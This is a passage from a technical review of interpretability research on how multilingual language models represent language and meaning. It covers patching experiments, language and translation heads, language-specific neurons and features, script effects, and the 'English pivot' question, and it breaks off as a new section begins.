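- One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer. The average therefore contained a fifth of the hidden state of the very word the model had to write. The definition experiment avoids this problem for French and English, since none of the donor words were in the language of the definition. The gain from averaging there was only slight.
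- The shared form might be English. If Llama 2 converts every input word to something like English "book" before translating it, the five states would agree without any of them being language-neutral. The logit lens gives some support to this idea.

The choice of words also limits the conclusion. The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable things in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary for learners, and the first experiment used only about 40 of them on each side. Lemons and books are much the same everywhere, and the words for them are common. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently, as might words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no one-word English equivalent. The translation test also checks only the first token of the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), who used patching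 to follow how shared concepts develop while EuroLLM trains, criticize earlier studies for not analyzing errors more deeply. Systematic failures on certain words or languages may not show up in an average probability.

### Patching whole sentences

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer at a time. In each run, they patched only once, before the model wrote its first token, and the model produced the rest of the translation on its own. Their main model was the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has not been tuned to follow instructions, and their data covered 22 combinations of a good and a bad direction.

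A patch can help because it brings in the sentence's content, or because it brings in something more general, such as the output language. To separate these, Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor state:

| Donor | What the patch does | Does the donor contain this sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Copies the state from the successful translation of the same sentence | Yes |
| Shuffled | Copies the state from the successful translation of a different sentence | No |
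| Mean | Copies the average state over all successful translations, scaled to the usual length | Only as one of many |
| Mean difference | Adds the successful average minus the failing average to the state already there | Only as one of many |

The mean difference is in effect a shift vector, computed from prompts instead of ordinary text.

In six combinations, the successful run wrote English and the failing run was supposed to write another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the patched output of these combinations against an English reference translation using chrF++, which counts shared character sequences and words. Patching at layer 15 raised the score by 6 to 8 points. Patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5 points for both the matched and shuffled donors, 31.8 for the mean and 29.4 for the mean difference. Depending on the combination, between 68 and 94 percent of the outputs were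 in English.

The equal scores for the matched and shuffled donors are the best evidence so far that the output language can be changed without changing the meaning. The shuffled state came from an unrelated sentence, yet the output was as close to the correct English translation as it was with the matched state. The meaning must therefore have come from the model's own prompt, and the patch supplied only the language. The mean difference worked just as well, so a single direction is enough to switch the language.

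Content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. In seven combinations, the two runs had the same output language, so a patch could improve only the content. The matched donor raised the score there by 1.8 points, while the shuffled one lowered it by 2.4. A state from the wrong sentence would lower the score only if it contained something about that sentence. In a multiple-choice reading test, patching from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. The shuffled and mean donors stayed at about 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. However, the answer is a letter from A to D, which is the same in every language, so the jump shows that the model's choice has reached the last token, but not that the passage has a language-neutral representation. Similarly, the state at layer 17 of a translation may hold little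 more than the likely first word.

Other output languages were much harder to transfer. Switching from Khmer to Chinese or Hindi worked in 44 and 42 percent of cases at best. For closely related languages it nearly always failed, with 12 percent for Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 percent for Ukrainian to Russian. When the language did change, it mostly took a patch at layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that Gemma settles on English by default, then on content, and only at about layer 24 on the specific language it will write. They report the same order in two other models:

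| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific output language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a small advantage in those layers, so the two stages are less distinct.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker than for the other two, since it depends on switches that usually fail. Logit lens results are consistent with this stage, as the probability of Cyrillic and Chinese characters rises only from layer 24 in Gemma. But the switches may fail for a simpler reason. The patch changes one state once, while the recipient's prompt still names the original language and contains five examples in it. After an English first word, the easiest continuation is English. But a Swedish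 first word may look like a Norwegian one, and the examples would then lead the model to continue in Norwegian.

"English default" may also be too narrow a name for the first stage, because the early switches include other high-resource languages in Latin script. Qian and Scherrer also selected cases in which the recipient run was going badly, often because Gemma knows little Kashmiri or Khmer, and a weak computation may be easier to override than a strong one. When the failing run had to write Kashmiri, all four donors changed the output language at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer note that almost any foreign text overrides the model's weak Kashmiri.

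### A switch that sparse features don't reproduce

They then asked whether the switch to English depends on a few features of a sparse autoencoder. For each layer, they tried to rebuild the mean difference from the directions of 50 features chosen for that purpose. The reconstruction captured 80 percent of the difference's squared length at layer 13, but only 48 percent at layer 15 and 54 percent at layer 16, where the switch happens. Using 100 features at layer 15 raised the share only to 54 percent.

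Adding the English features and removing those of the original language didn't switch the output to English either. The researchers picked three to seven features per layer after checking by hand which texts activate each one. The output was in English at most 5 percent of the time, as it was without any patch, while patching in the full donor states produced English 76 to 97 percent of the time.

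For closely related languages, the pattern reversed. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95 percent of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian, but adding them didn't change the output language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a direction can be easy to describe with a few features without affecting the output at that token, and can affect the output without being easy to describe this way. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. Even copying the full state between related languages switched only 6 to 7 percent of the outputs at these layers, against 0 to 3 percent without a patch, so there was almost no effect for the features to reproduce.

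Language features can still be useful despite the failure with English. Wong and colleagues used a handful of them to steer a Gemma 3 model of the same size into the intended language. Patching one token before the first word is a much smaller intervention than steering, and it may be too small for a few features to work.

Removing features gave clearer results. Qian and Scherrer divided the features active in each donor state into those shared by at least 90 percent of the sentences and those specific to the sentence. Subtracting the sentence-specific features improved the patched output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but worsened it from layer 17 onwards, by 3.6 points at layer 17 and 18.5 at layer 28. So the output begins to depend on these features at layer 17, where patching had located the content.

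These results hold only for Gemma, whose autoencoders rebuild 90 to 96 percent of a hidden state at this token. Qwen's rebuild 45 to 73 percent, and Llama's rebuild 26 to 55 percent. The feature patch failed on Qwen too, but Qwen's autoencoders miss so much of the hidden state that the failure is weak evidence about the model itself. The test was not run on Llama. The order of the three stages doesn't depend on the autoencoders.

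### Separate attention heads for language and meaning

Patching a hidden state shows when information is available at a token but not which parts of the network put it there. *Translation Heads* addresses this second question for whole sentences, in models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families. It covers translation in both directions between English and ten other languages, including Swahili and Wolof.

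The prompts contain five sentences with their translations and no instructions, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. The researchers corrupted the examples by replacing the translations either with correct ones in a mixture of languages, to hide the output language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language, to hide that the paired sentences have the same meaning. They then ran the corrupted prompt, replaced one attention head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. A head that restores this probability when the output language is hidden is a language head, and one that restores it when the shared meaning is hidden is a translation head.

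A head's effect depends on which token of the sentence the model is about to write. The researchers chose the position where the model's predictions differed most between the intact and spoiled prompts. This choice mattered little for finding the heads, since using the first token of the translation gave mostly the same ones.

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out in each direction, which the paper puts at under 1 percent of the total, and they were largely the same across directions. A single example in the prompt was enough to find them. Language heads and translation heads were mostly different, though they overlapped more than chance would predict. In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers took the top 5 percent of each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either, which gave 0.13. This means about a quarter of each list was also on the other, compared with about one head in twenty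 for two random lists of that size.

The researchers then tried to produce translations using these heads alone. They gave Gemma 3 12B an English sentence in a question-and-answer format, with no examples and no mention of translation. During generation, they added the average outputs of the top 1 percent of language heads and the top 1 percent of translation heads. The translations were comparable in quality to those from an ordinary translation request. Adding the outputs of only one group produced much worse translations.

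In five sample English-to-French translations, the model with only the translation heads translated every sentence correctly, but two translations were in Chinese and one was in Spanish. With only the language heads, it always wrote French and fully translated three sentences, but its whole answer to the other two was "Vrai" ("true"). The researchers take this as evidence that the two groups do different jobs. The separation is incomplete, since each group alone sometimes produced a full French translation, perhaps because the averages for both groups came from prompts that demonstrated translation into French.

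Disabling heads revealed a clearer difference between translating from English and translating into it. When the model translated from English, disabling language heads that made up 1 percent of all heads caused it to mix several languages within a sentence. Disabling translation heads degraded its output more gradually, and it often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly. When the model translated into English, it wrote English whichever heads were disabled, but disabling the translation heads ruined the quality. Disabling random heads had much less effect. The language heads therefore seem to be needed mainly to move the model away from English, which agrees with Qian and Scherrer's early default.

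The averages from translation heads also worked across translation directions. For instance, when the researchers combined the French language heads with translation heads measured on a different pair of languages, the quality hardly changed. The exception was Wolof, which the model translates poorly anyway. Projected onto the vocabulary, the strongest language head's average in Gemma 3 4B gave tokens such as "French", "Québec" and "France" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The strongest translation head's average gave assorted tokens in many scripts. These heads supply an instruction to keep the meaning, not the meaning itself, so their independence from language doesn't show that concepts are also independent of language.

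### Factual questions and the opposite order

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched the last token of factual statements such as "The capital of France is". Each statement has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer, or object (Paris). They used two text generators trained on many languages, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), and mT5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder. The donor was always in English when the languages differed, and the tests included only facts that the model already got right. By changing two of the three properties at a time, they could tell which ones a state contained:

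| Donor | Recipient | Answer in the middle layers | What the donor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | Relation |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | Language |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París", in Spanish | Relation, but not language |

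In the third case, the patched state turned a Spanish question about France's language into one about its capital, and the model still answered in Spanish. In XGLM and EuroLLM, this happened at earlier layers than those where the patch changed the answer's language. The relation therefore reaches the last token first, followed by the language, and then the model extracts the answer from the subject. The subject came from the recipient's prompt in all three cases, so a state from an English prompt could act on a Spanish "Alemania". Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, while answer extraction is language-specific.

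They contrast this order with that of Dumas and colleagues, who describe the two orders as opposite. But "content" refers to different things in the two studies. The donor and recipient translation prompts always share the relation "is the translation of", so patching between them can't show when that relation arrives. The concept "book" corresponds to the answer to a factual question, and in both studies this comes after the language. Both studies are consistent with the order of relation, then language, then answer.

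The tasks also differ in how they specify the language. A translation prompt names the output language in every example and again right before the answer. A factual statement never names it, so the model has to infer it from the words. The model could in principle do this early or late, and there is less need than in translation to identify the language before working out the question.

Qian and Scherrer's results are harder to reconcile with those of Dumas and colleagues. Qian and Scherrer report that the specific output language is set after the content, but in Dumas and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, the language was set to Italian by layer 12 and the content to "book" only from layer 16. Italian, a well-resourced language in Latin script, may be one of the languages that switch early. The patch in the "book" and "lemon" example changed the output from Chinese to Italian. Patching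 a prompt with Chinese output into one with Italian output would show whether Chinese arrives later. The length of the output may also matter. A model can translate a single word in one step, but it has to choose the first word of a sentence before producing the rest, so part of the content may reach the last token before the language is certain.

Fierro and colleagues always used English donors, so their "language" stage may also be the early move to English that Qian and Scherrer describe, and other languages might reach the last token later.

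The network's architecture also seems to matter. In mT5, the relation reached the last token at layers 15 to 21 and the language at layers 15 to 19, and patching almost never separated them. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because every layer of mT5's decoder has access to the same finished encoding of the prompt, so the relation and the language don't need to be read at different layers. In a decoder-only model, the prompt's hidden states change from layer to layer, and the last token may receive each piece of information at the layer where it is clearest.

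## Which parts of the network carry language, and is it language or script they respond to?

Besides attention heads, such as the language and translation heads, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. It computes several thousand weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and combines the results into an update to the hidden state. Each sum, together with its function, is called a neuron. Much of the research on where a model handles language has looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language.

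### Neurons that fire mostly in one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in seven languages, 100 million tokens of each, through Llama 2 and other models of the time. For every neuron, they recorded the share of tokens in each language on which its output was above zero. They divided these shares by their sum to get proportions q(l), and computed the entropy

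H = −Σ q(l) ln q(l)

Tang and colleagues used language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to measure how evenly a neuron fires across seven languages. A neuron that fires equally often in all seven has the highest possible entropy, ln 7 ≈ 1.95, while one that fires on 60 percent of French tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in every other language has an entropy of 0.75. They kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and assigned each to every language in which it fired often enough. For that model, the threshold was more than 51.5 percent of tokens. English had only 836 neurons, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154.

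To see what the neurons do, they set the neurons of one language to zero and had the model answer open-ended questions in every language. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
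| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Answers in each language suffered most when that language's own neurons were turned off, and turning off random neurons hardly mattered. But French answers suffered almost as much from turning off the Spanish neurons as from turning off the French ones. Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, but they are referring to perplexity, and the damage to written answers spread more widely. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A value of 50 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

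Most of the neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons convert each language into a shared form and the late ones convert it back into words. This fits the average similarity between translated sentences, which rises in the early layers and falls towards the end.

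### Retests on newer models

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B across 16 languages. They trained both models on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. Setting a language's neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text in that language. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, where it finds an answer in a passage, the F1 score fell by 4 to 30 points. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing doesn't significantly harm performance on tasks, but that is true only of XNLI. Choosing a label such as "follows" or "contradicts" may depend less on these neurons than producing a phrase in Hindi does.

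One problem they raise with the method is that neurons in these models can have negative outputs, so zero is not necessarily their "off" position. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) supports this point. It found that setting the neurons to zero was not enough to make either Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Nemo fall back on another language, and had to set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo.

The second problem is that LAPE depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that fires on both Hindi and Marathi looks specific to Hindi if Marathi isn't included. Mondal and colleagues tried a definition without this dependence, based on how often a neuron's output is unusually high for that neuron. It selected almost entirely different neurons from LAPE, and setting those to zero lowered the XQuAD score by at most about 3 points.

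A low entropy also doesn't show that a neuron controls anything. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) points out that LAPE finds neurons whose firing correlates with a language, without testing whether changing them makes the model write in it. The selected neurons are also not the only ones that matter. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that switching off a language's own neurons together with those it shares with a few other languages does clearly more damage than switching off its own alone.

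Some evidence suggests that content can survive the loss of such neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that appear to move hidden states from a shared region towards the region of the output language. With the top 1,000 switched off, Llama 3 8B often produced gibberish but sometimes wrote coherent text in another language, such as English, that still addressed the question. Aya Expanse 8B broke down less often but repeated itself a lot.

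### Language features in sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes language neurons hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to be more specific. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* looked for language features in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, using translations of the same sentences in ten languages. Each feature's score for a language is its average strength on text in that language minus its average strength on text in the other nine. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

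The researchers then deleted the top two features of a language by projecting their directions out of every hidden state at one layer. This made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but only slightly worse in the others, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. In some layers, deleting the two French features together worsened predictions of French text by more than the sum of the separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese texts, the effects just added up. The damage was close to zero for Japanese at every layer but noticeable for Spanish at some. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

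Another experiment tested whether the features respond to words or to their surroundings. GPT-4o wrote short sentences ending in a noun, and the researchers replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. After a Spanish beginning, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature much more than they did alone, though less than Spanish nouns did, and they activated their own language's feature less. Both changes were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones and grew in deeper layers. A Korean noun has the same characters with or without the Spanish context, so these features can't be detecting only the characters of the current token.

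*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted LAPE to features in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature passed if it was active on more than 10 percent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 percent of its examples, and no other language reached half its rate. Of about two million features, 540 passed. Most were in the middle and late layers, as were most features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Counting the active features for each language identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language classifier.

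### Circuits that several languages share

A list of active features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced these connections in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features represented smallness and the operation of finding an opposite, while separate features represented the language of the answer. To measure sharing beyond this prompt, they listed the features active in a paragraph and in its translation, then divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it.

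In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of method to models they had trained themselves. A cross-layer transcoder is a network that imitates the feed-forward parts of a model. At each layer it turns the hidden state into a few active features, and each feature contributes directly to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then calculate how much one feature adds to another and draw the strongest connections as a graph.

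The main models had 12 layers and 178 million parameters. English made up between 90 and 20 percent of the four training mixtures, with the rest split evenly between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over the five languages. In every mixture, the average entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. A model trained only on the other four languages had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore develop without mostly English training data. The curve did not appear in models with only four layers.

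The graphs for individual prompts had the same three-part structure. The English, French and German versions of "Autumn, winter, fall, and spring are the four" activated shared features in the middle and separate ones at the end. Switching off the late features of one language and adding those of another made the correct word in the new language much more likely. To make it the model's first choice, the researchers usually had to change more features or search for the right intervention strength. A few of these late features were active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in their language. Most of the tokens on which they were inactive were at the start of a text, where French, English and German are hard to tell apart.

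English had fewer of these features than other languages when it dominated the training data, just as it had fewer neurons in Llama 2. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a dominant language is the default and so needs less explicit marking. That would also explain why Wong and colleagues could delete the English features in their models with hardly any effect.

Researchers also find neurons shared across languages in larger models when they select neurons by task instead of language. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model that matter for a given type of fact. Switching them off lowered accuracy on that type of fact in nearly all of the five other languages tested, including Chinese and Japanese.

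### What happens when the script changes

The early and late layers, which are closest to the tokens, contain most of the language-specific units. A unit that responds only to Russian text may therefore be detecting Cyrillic letters rather than Russian. There were already hints of such script detection in Tang and colleagues' results. About a quarter of the Chinese neurons and the Japanese neurons were the same, which they attribute to characters the two languages share. When they switched off the Chinese neurons and asked a question in Simplified Chinese, the model answered partly in English and partly in Traditional Chinese, the same language in an older set of characters. It also put Latin letters in the middle of the Chinese name for Mount Everest.

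Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether units respond to language or script in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used LAPE to find language neurons and its sparse-autoencoder version to find language features, then changed the text and repeated the search. A unit that responds to Hindi rather than its script should still be identified as a Hindi unit when the Hindi is written in Latin letters.

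They used a rule-based program to romanize sentences in languages including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, once with diacritics and once without. The overlap between the original and romanized lists, measured as in the Claude study, averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Even the two romanized versions had largely different lists. The romanized lists had almost nothing in common with the English one, so writing the text in Latin letters didn't make these units respond as they do to English.

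In the smaller Llama, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, then fell, while the overlap for features stayed low in every layer. Verma and colleagues conclude that script differences persist well beyond the first layers, where different tokens make them unavoidable.

For comparison, they shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys the syntax but keeps the vocabulary and script. The overlap with the original lists was then about 0.60, and often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. The high overlap is less informative for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which people write without spaces between words, because a program that splits text at spaces would leave most of their sentences nearly intact. But Korean and Russian do use spaces, so their results still support the general conclusion that these units respond mostly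 to which words or characters occur and only a little to their order.

### How much of this is really about script?

One objection is that the models may not understand romanized text. Verma and colleagues tested this by having the models translate it into English and scoring the translations with BERTScore, which uses an encoder to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Llama 3 8B did almost as well on romanized Russian as on Russian in Cyrillic (0.67 against 0.75). But its score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi, from 0.69 to 0.29 for Chinese and from 0.68 to 0.14 for Korean. The paper presents these results as proof that the models understand romanized text, which is fair for Russian and Bulgarian but doubtful for most of the other languages. Unit lists for text the model can't read are weak evidence of how it stores the language. Russian is the best evidence, and Verma and colleagues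 report that the lists remained largely separate there too.

The overlap also more than doubled between the smaller and the larger Llama, while translation from romanized text improved. Verma and colleagues regard the separation as a lasting feature of the architecture, but two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether the separation would keep shrinking in larger models.

LAPE itself may exaggerate the effect. Verma and colleagues romanized all the texts before repeating the search, so both the Hindi text and the languages it was compared with changed. In the first search, a neuron that fires on Devanagari letters looks specific to Hindi and Marathi. In the second, no text contains Devanagari, and a neuron that fires on Latin letters fires on every language, so LAPE no longer selects it. Romanization leaves English text practically unchanged, yet Verma and colleagues list some English neurons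 as present only for the original script. Those neurons presumably dropped off the English list because the other languages had changed.

Verma and colleagues also tested which neurons the models need to produce text. They either set neurons to zero or replaced their values with averages from the other language, English or Hindi. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B relative to the unmodified model, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

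| Neurons changed | Intervention | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still listed after shuffling | Set to zero | 1.12 (0.95) | 2.79 (1.06) |
| Not listed after shuffling | Set to zero | 0.96 (1.04) | 1.08 (0.95) |
| Still listed after romanization | Other language's average | 0.95 (0.99) | 1.05 (0.98) |
| Not listed after romanization | Other language's average | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.31 (0.97) |

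The paper's main text concludes that models most need the neurons that remain stable when script or word order changes. The table supports this for word order but suggests the opposite for script. The neurons that stayed on the list in both scripts had little effect, while those tied to the original script had large effects, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The 0.31 for Hindi isn't an improvement, because many of the model's continuations had switched to English. In Llama 3 8B, the same replacement multiplied the perplexity on Hindi by 7.7.

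Something may be wrong with how these perplexities were measured. For English, the ratios and absolute changes reported in the paper imply that the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B had an average perplexity of about 2,350, but a working model should score in the tens on ordinary English sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off random neurons cut the English perplexity to less than a third of its normal value, which is just as implausible.

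The text the models generated is better evidence. When Verma and colleagues switched off the neurons that had remained stable under shuffling, Hindi words began in Devanagari and ended in Latin letters. Gemma wrote the Chinese name for Stanford as two Chinese characters followed by "ford". Switching off random neurons didn't produce such mixtures. The model still seemed to retain the word it was writing but not the script, much like Llama 2 with the name of Mount Everest.

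Units selected in both scripts seem to be more abstract. Verma and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict a language's family, syntax and sound system from the average output of each unit, and these units gave the best predictions. Family was predictable from early layers, and sound systems mainly in the deepest ones. However, the scores are averages of the best result for each type of property, and picking the best of many probes fitted to a small set of languages will produce some good scores by chance.

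### Separating language from script, tokens and topic

Every method in this section finds units by comparing texts that differ in language, and such texts usually differ in several other ways too. Different comparisons hold different things constant:

| Comparison | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One language in two scripts | Language from script | Script and tokens; an unfamiliar spelling may also confuse the model |
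| Two languages in one script | Language from script | Language and vocabulary |
| Original and shuffled sentences | Word order from vocabulary | Vocabulary and script |
| One word after different contexts | The surrounding language from the word's own tokens | The language and script of the context |
| Translations of the same texts | Language from topic | Language, script and tokens |

For the first comparison, the best cases are languages that people routinely write in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters, because the model will have seen both in training. Hindi and Urdu are nearly such a case, since they're largely the same language in everyday speech but use Devanagari and a form of the Arabic script. Their language vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were about as close to each other as those of Catalan and Galician, so script doesn't dominate the average hidden state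 as it seems to dominate the lists of units. Mathewson's comparison of languages with different scripts supports this conclusion.

The second comparison shows that script can't fully explain the units either. French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use Latin letters, but LAPE found largely separate groups of neurons for them in Llama 2. Programming languages are an extreme case because they share almost all their characters. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. Switching off the neurons for one programming language usually hurt performance in that language most. The method worked badly for languages such as C# and Java, which resemble several others, and when more than about 12,500 neurons were switched off, performance in other languages sometimes suffered more. These neurons may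 be responding to characteristic keywords rather than to an abstract language identity.

Only the fourth comparison keeps the word itself fixed. In one example, Spanish beginnings activated the Spanish feature on Korean nouns. Martins and Dunn provide a cleaner example, because the two languages they compare also share a script. They used strings that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, and the hidden states of these strings moved towards the language of the preceding sentence.

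Tokenization is harder to isolate. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, but it still split Arabic words into many small pieces, which the first layers had to reassemble. A unit that reassembles these pieces would look specific to Arabic, although its function depends on how the tokenizer splits words. Harrasse and colleagues also report a feature that links the Arabic word for heart, "qalb", with change or turning, and describe it as a recovered etymology. Arabic spells the words for heart and turning the same way, so the feature may only be responding to the spelling.

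Topic and style can also be mistaken for language. Tang and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues selected their neurons on Wikipedia text, whose subjects differ from one language edition to another. Andrylie and colleagues used translated collections, but two of their English features still seem to divide English by style, with one responding to the fillers and repetitions of conversation and the other to the dates, numbers and names of formal writing. A neuron that responds to French cooking or French politics would be even easier to mistake for a French neuron. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate language from culture by assembling 69 datasets from six cultural groups and sorting neurons into those specific to a language, to a culture or to both. It then switches off each group and compares the damage with that from switching off the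 same number of random neurons.

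## Do multilingual models work in English inside?

A model can store each concept once and still favor one language, because the shared form may be the English form or close to it. Llama 2 is a good test case because English made up 89.7 percent of the two trillion tokens in its training data. German made up 0.17 percent and Chinese 0.13 percent, though even 0.13 percent is 2.6 billion tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to test whether Llama 2 passes through English when it translates between two other languages. Most later work on latent language either extends this study or disputes how to interpret it.

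### From "fleur" to 花

The researchers needed prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to only one language. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and stops at the opening quotation mark of the Chinese word, so the next token should be 花 (flower). They focused on Chinese because Llama 2 has single tokens for many Chinese words, and they kept only words whose English translation is also a single token. After each layer, they applied the logit lens to the prompt's last token and recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower". In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill in the blank in a short definition.

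In the first half of the layers, the logit lens gave neither word a noticeable probability. Then "flower" rose sharply, and 花 overtook it only near the end. These are the figures for translation into Chinese by the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers:

| Layers | Entropy of the predicted next token | Token energy | Likelier version of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
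| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits | About 20 percent | Neither |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20 percent | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Rising to 30 percent | Chinese |

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the possible tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a prediction that gave them all the same probability would have an entropy of about 15 bits. The entropy is close to that for the first 40 layers, where the logit lens produces little more than noise.

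The English phase also appeared in the two smaller versions of Llama 2, in Mistral 7B, and in translations into German, French, Russian and Estonian. The input word, such as "fleur", had practically no probability at any layer, so the middle layers don't simply repeat the input. The pattern was less regular in the repetition task, where the probabilities of Chinese words rose together with those of their English equivalents. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary is responsible. All their Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian words. But their Estonian results count against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers in the repetition task.

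Token energy is their geometric measure. The logit lens misses any part of the hidden state that is perpendicular to the output-word vectors. In the 70B model, the output-word vectors point in some directions much more than in others, with a quarter of the principal directions accounting for half of their variation. To find out how far a hidden state h lies along the directions that words favor, Wendler and colleagues calculated

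E² = average of cos²(h, u) ÷ average of cos²(u, u′)

where u and u′ run over all the output-word vectors. A state that points the way a typical word does has an energy E of 100 percent, and a state perpendicular to every word has an energy of zero. During the English phase, the energy was still about 20 percent. It rose only when the prediction switched to Chinese.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* concludes that the model processes text in three phases. It first assembles tokens into words and larger units. It then works in an abstract "concept space", where the hidden state carries much that is irrelevant to the next token. In the last layers, it turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards the rest, so a larger share of the hidden state bears on the next token (higher "token energy"). Concept space lies nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned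 mostly from English. On this account, English is a pivot because it shapes the concepts the model uses, not because the model first translates into English words.

The low energy counts against the simplest pivot story, in which the hidden state at layer 60 is the word "flower" ready for output. If it were, its energy would probably be about as high as the energy of 花 at layer 80. But token energy doesn't show what the rest of the hidden state contains, which may be context, the target language, or English-specific information that the logit lens can't decode.

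### Three readings of the English phase

The English phase has at least three possible explanations, and each leads to different predictions:

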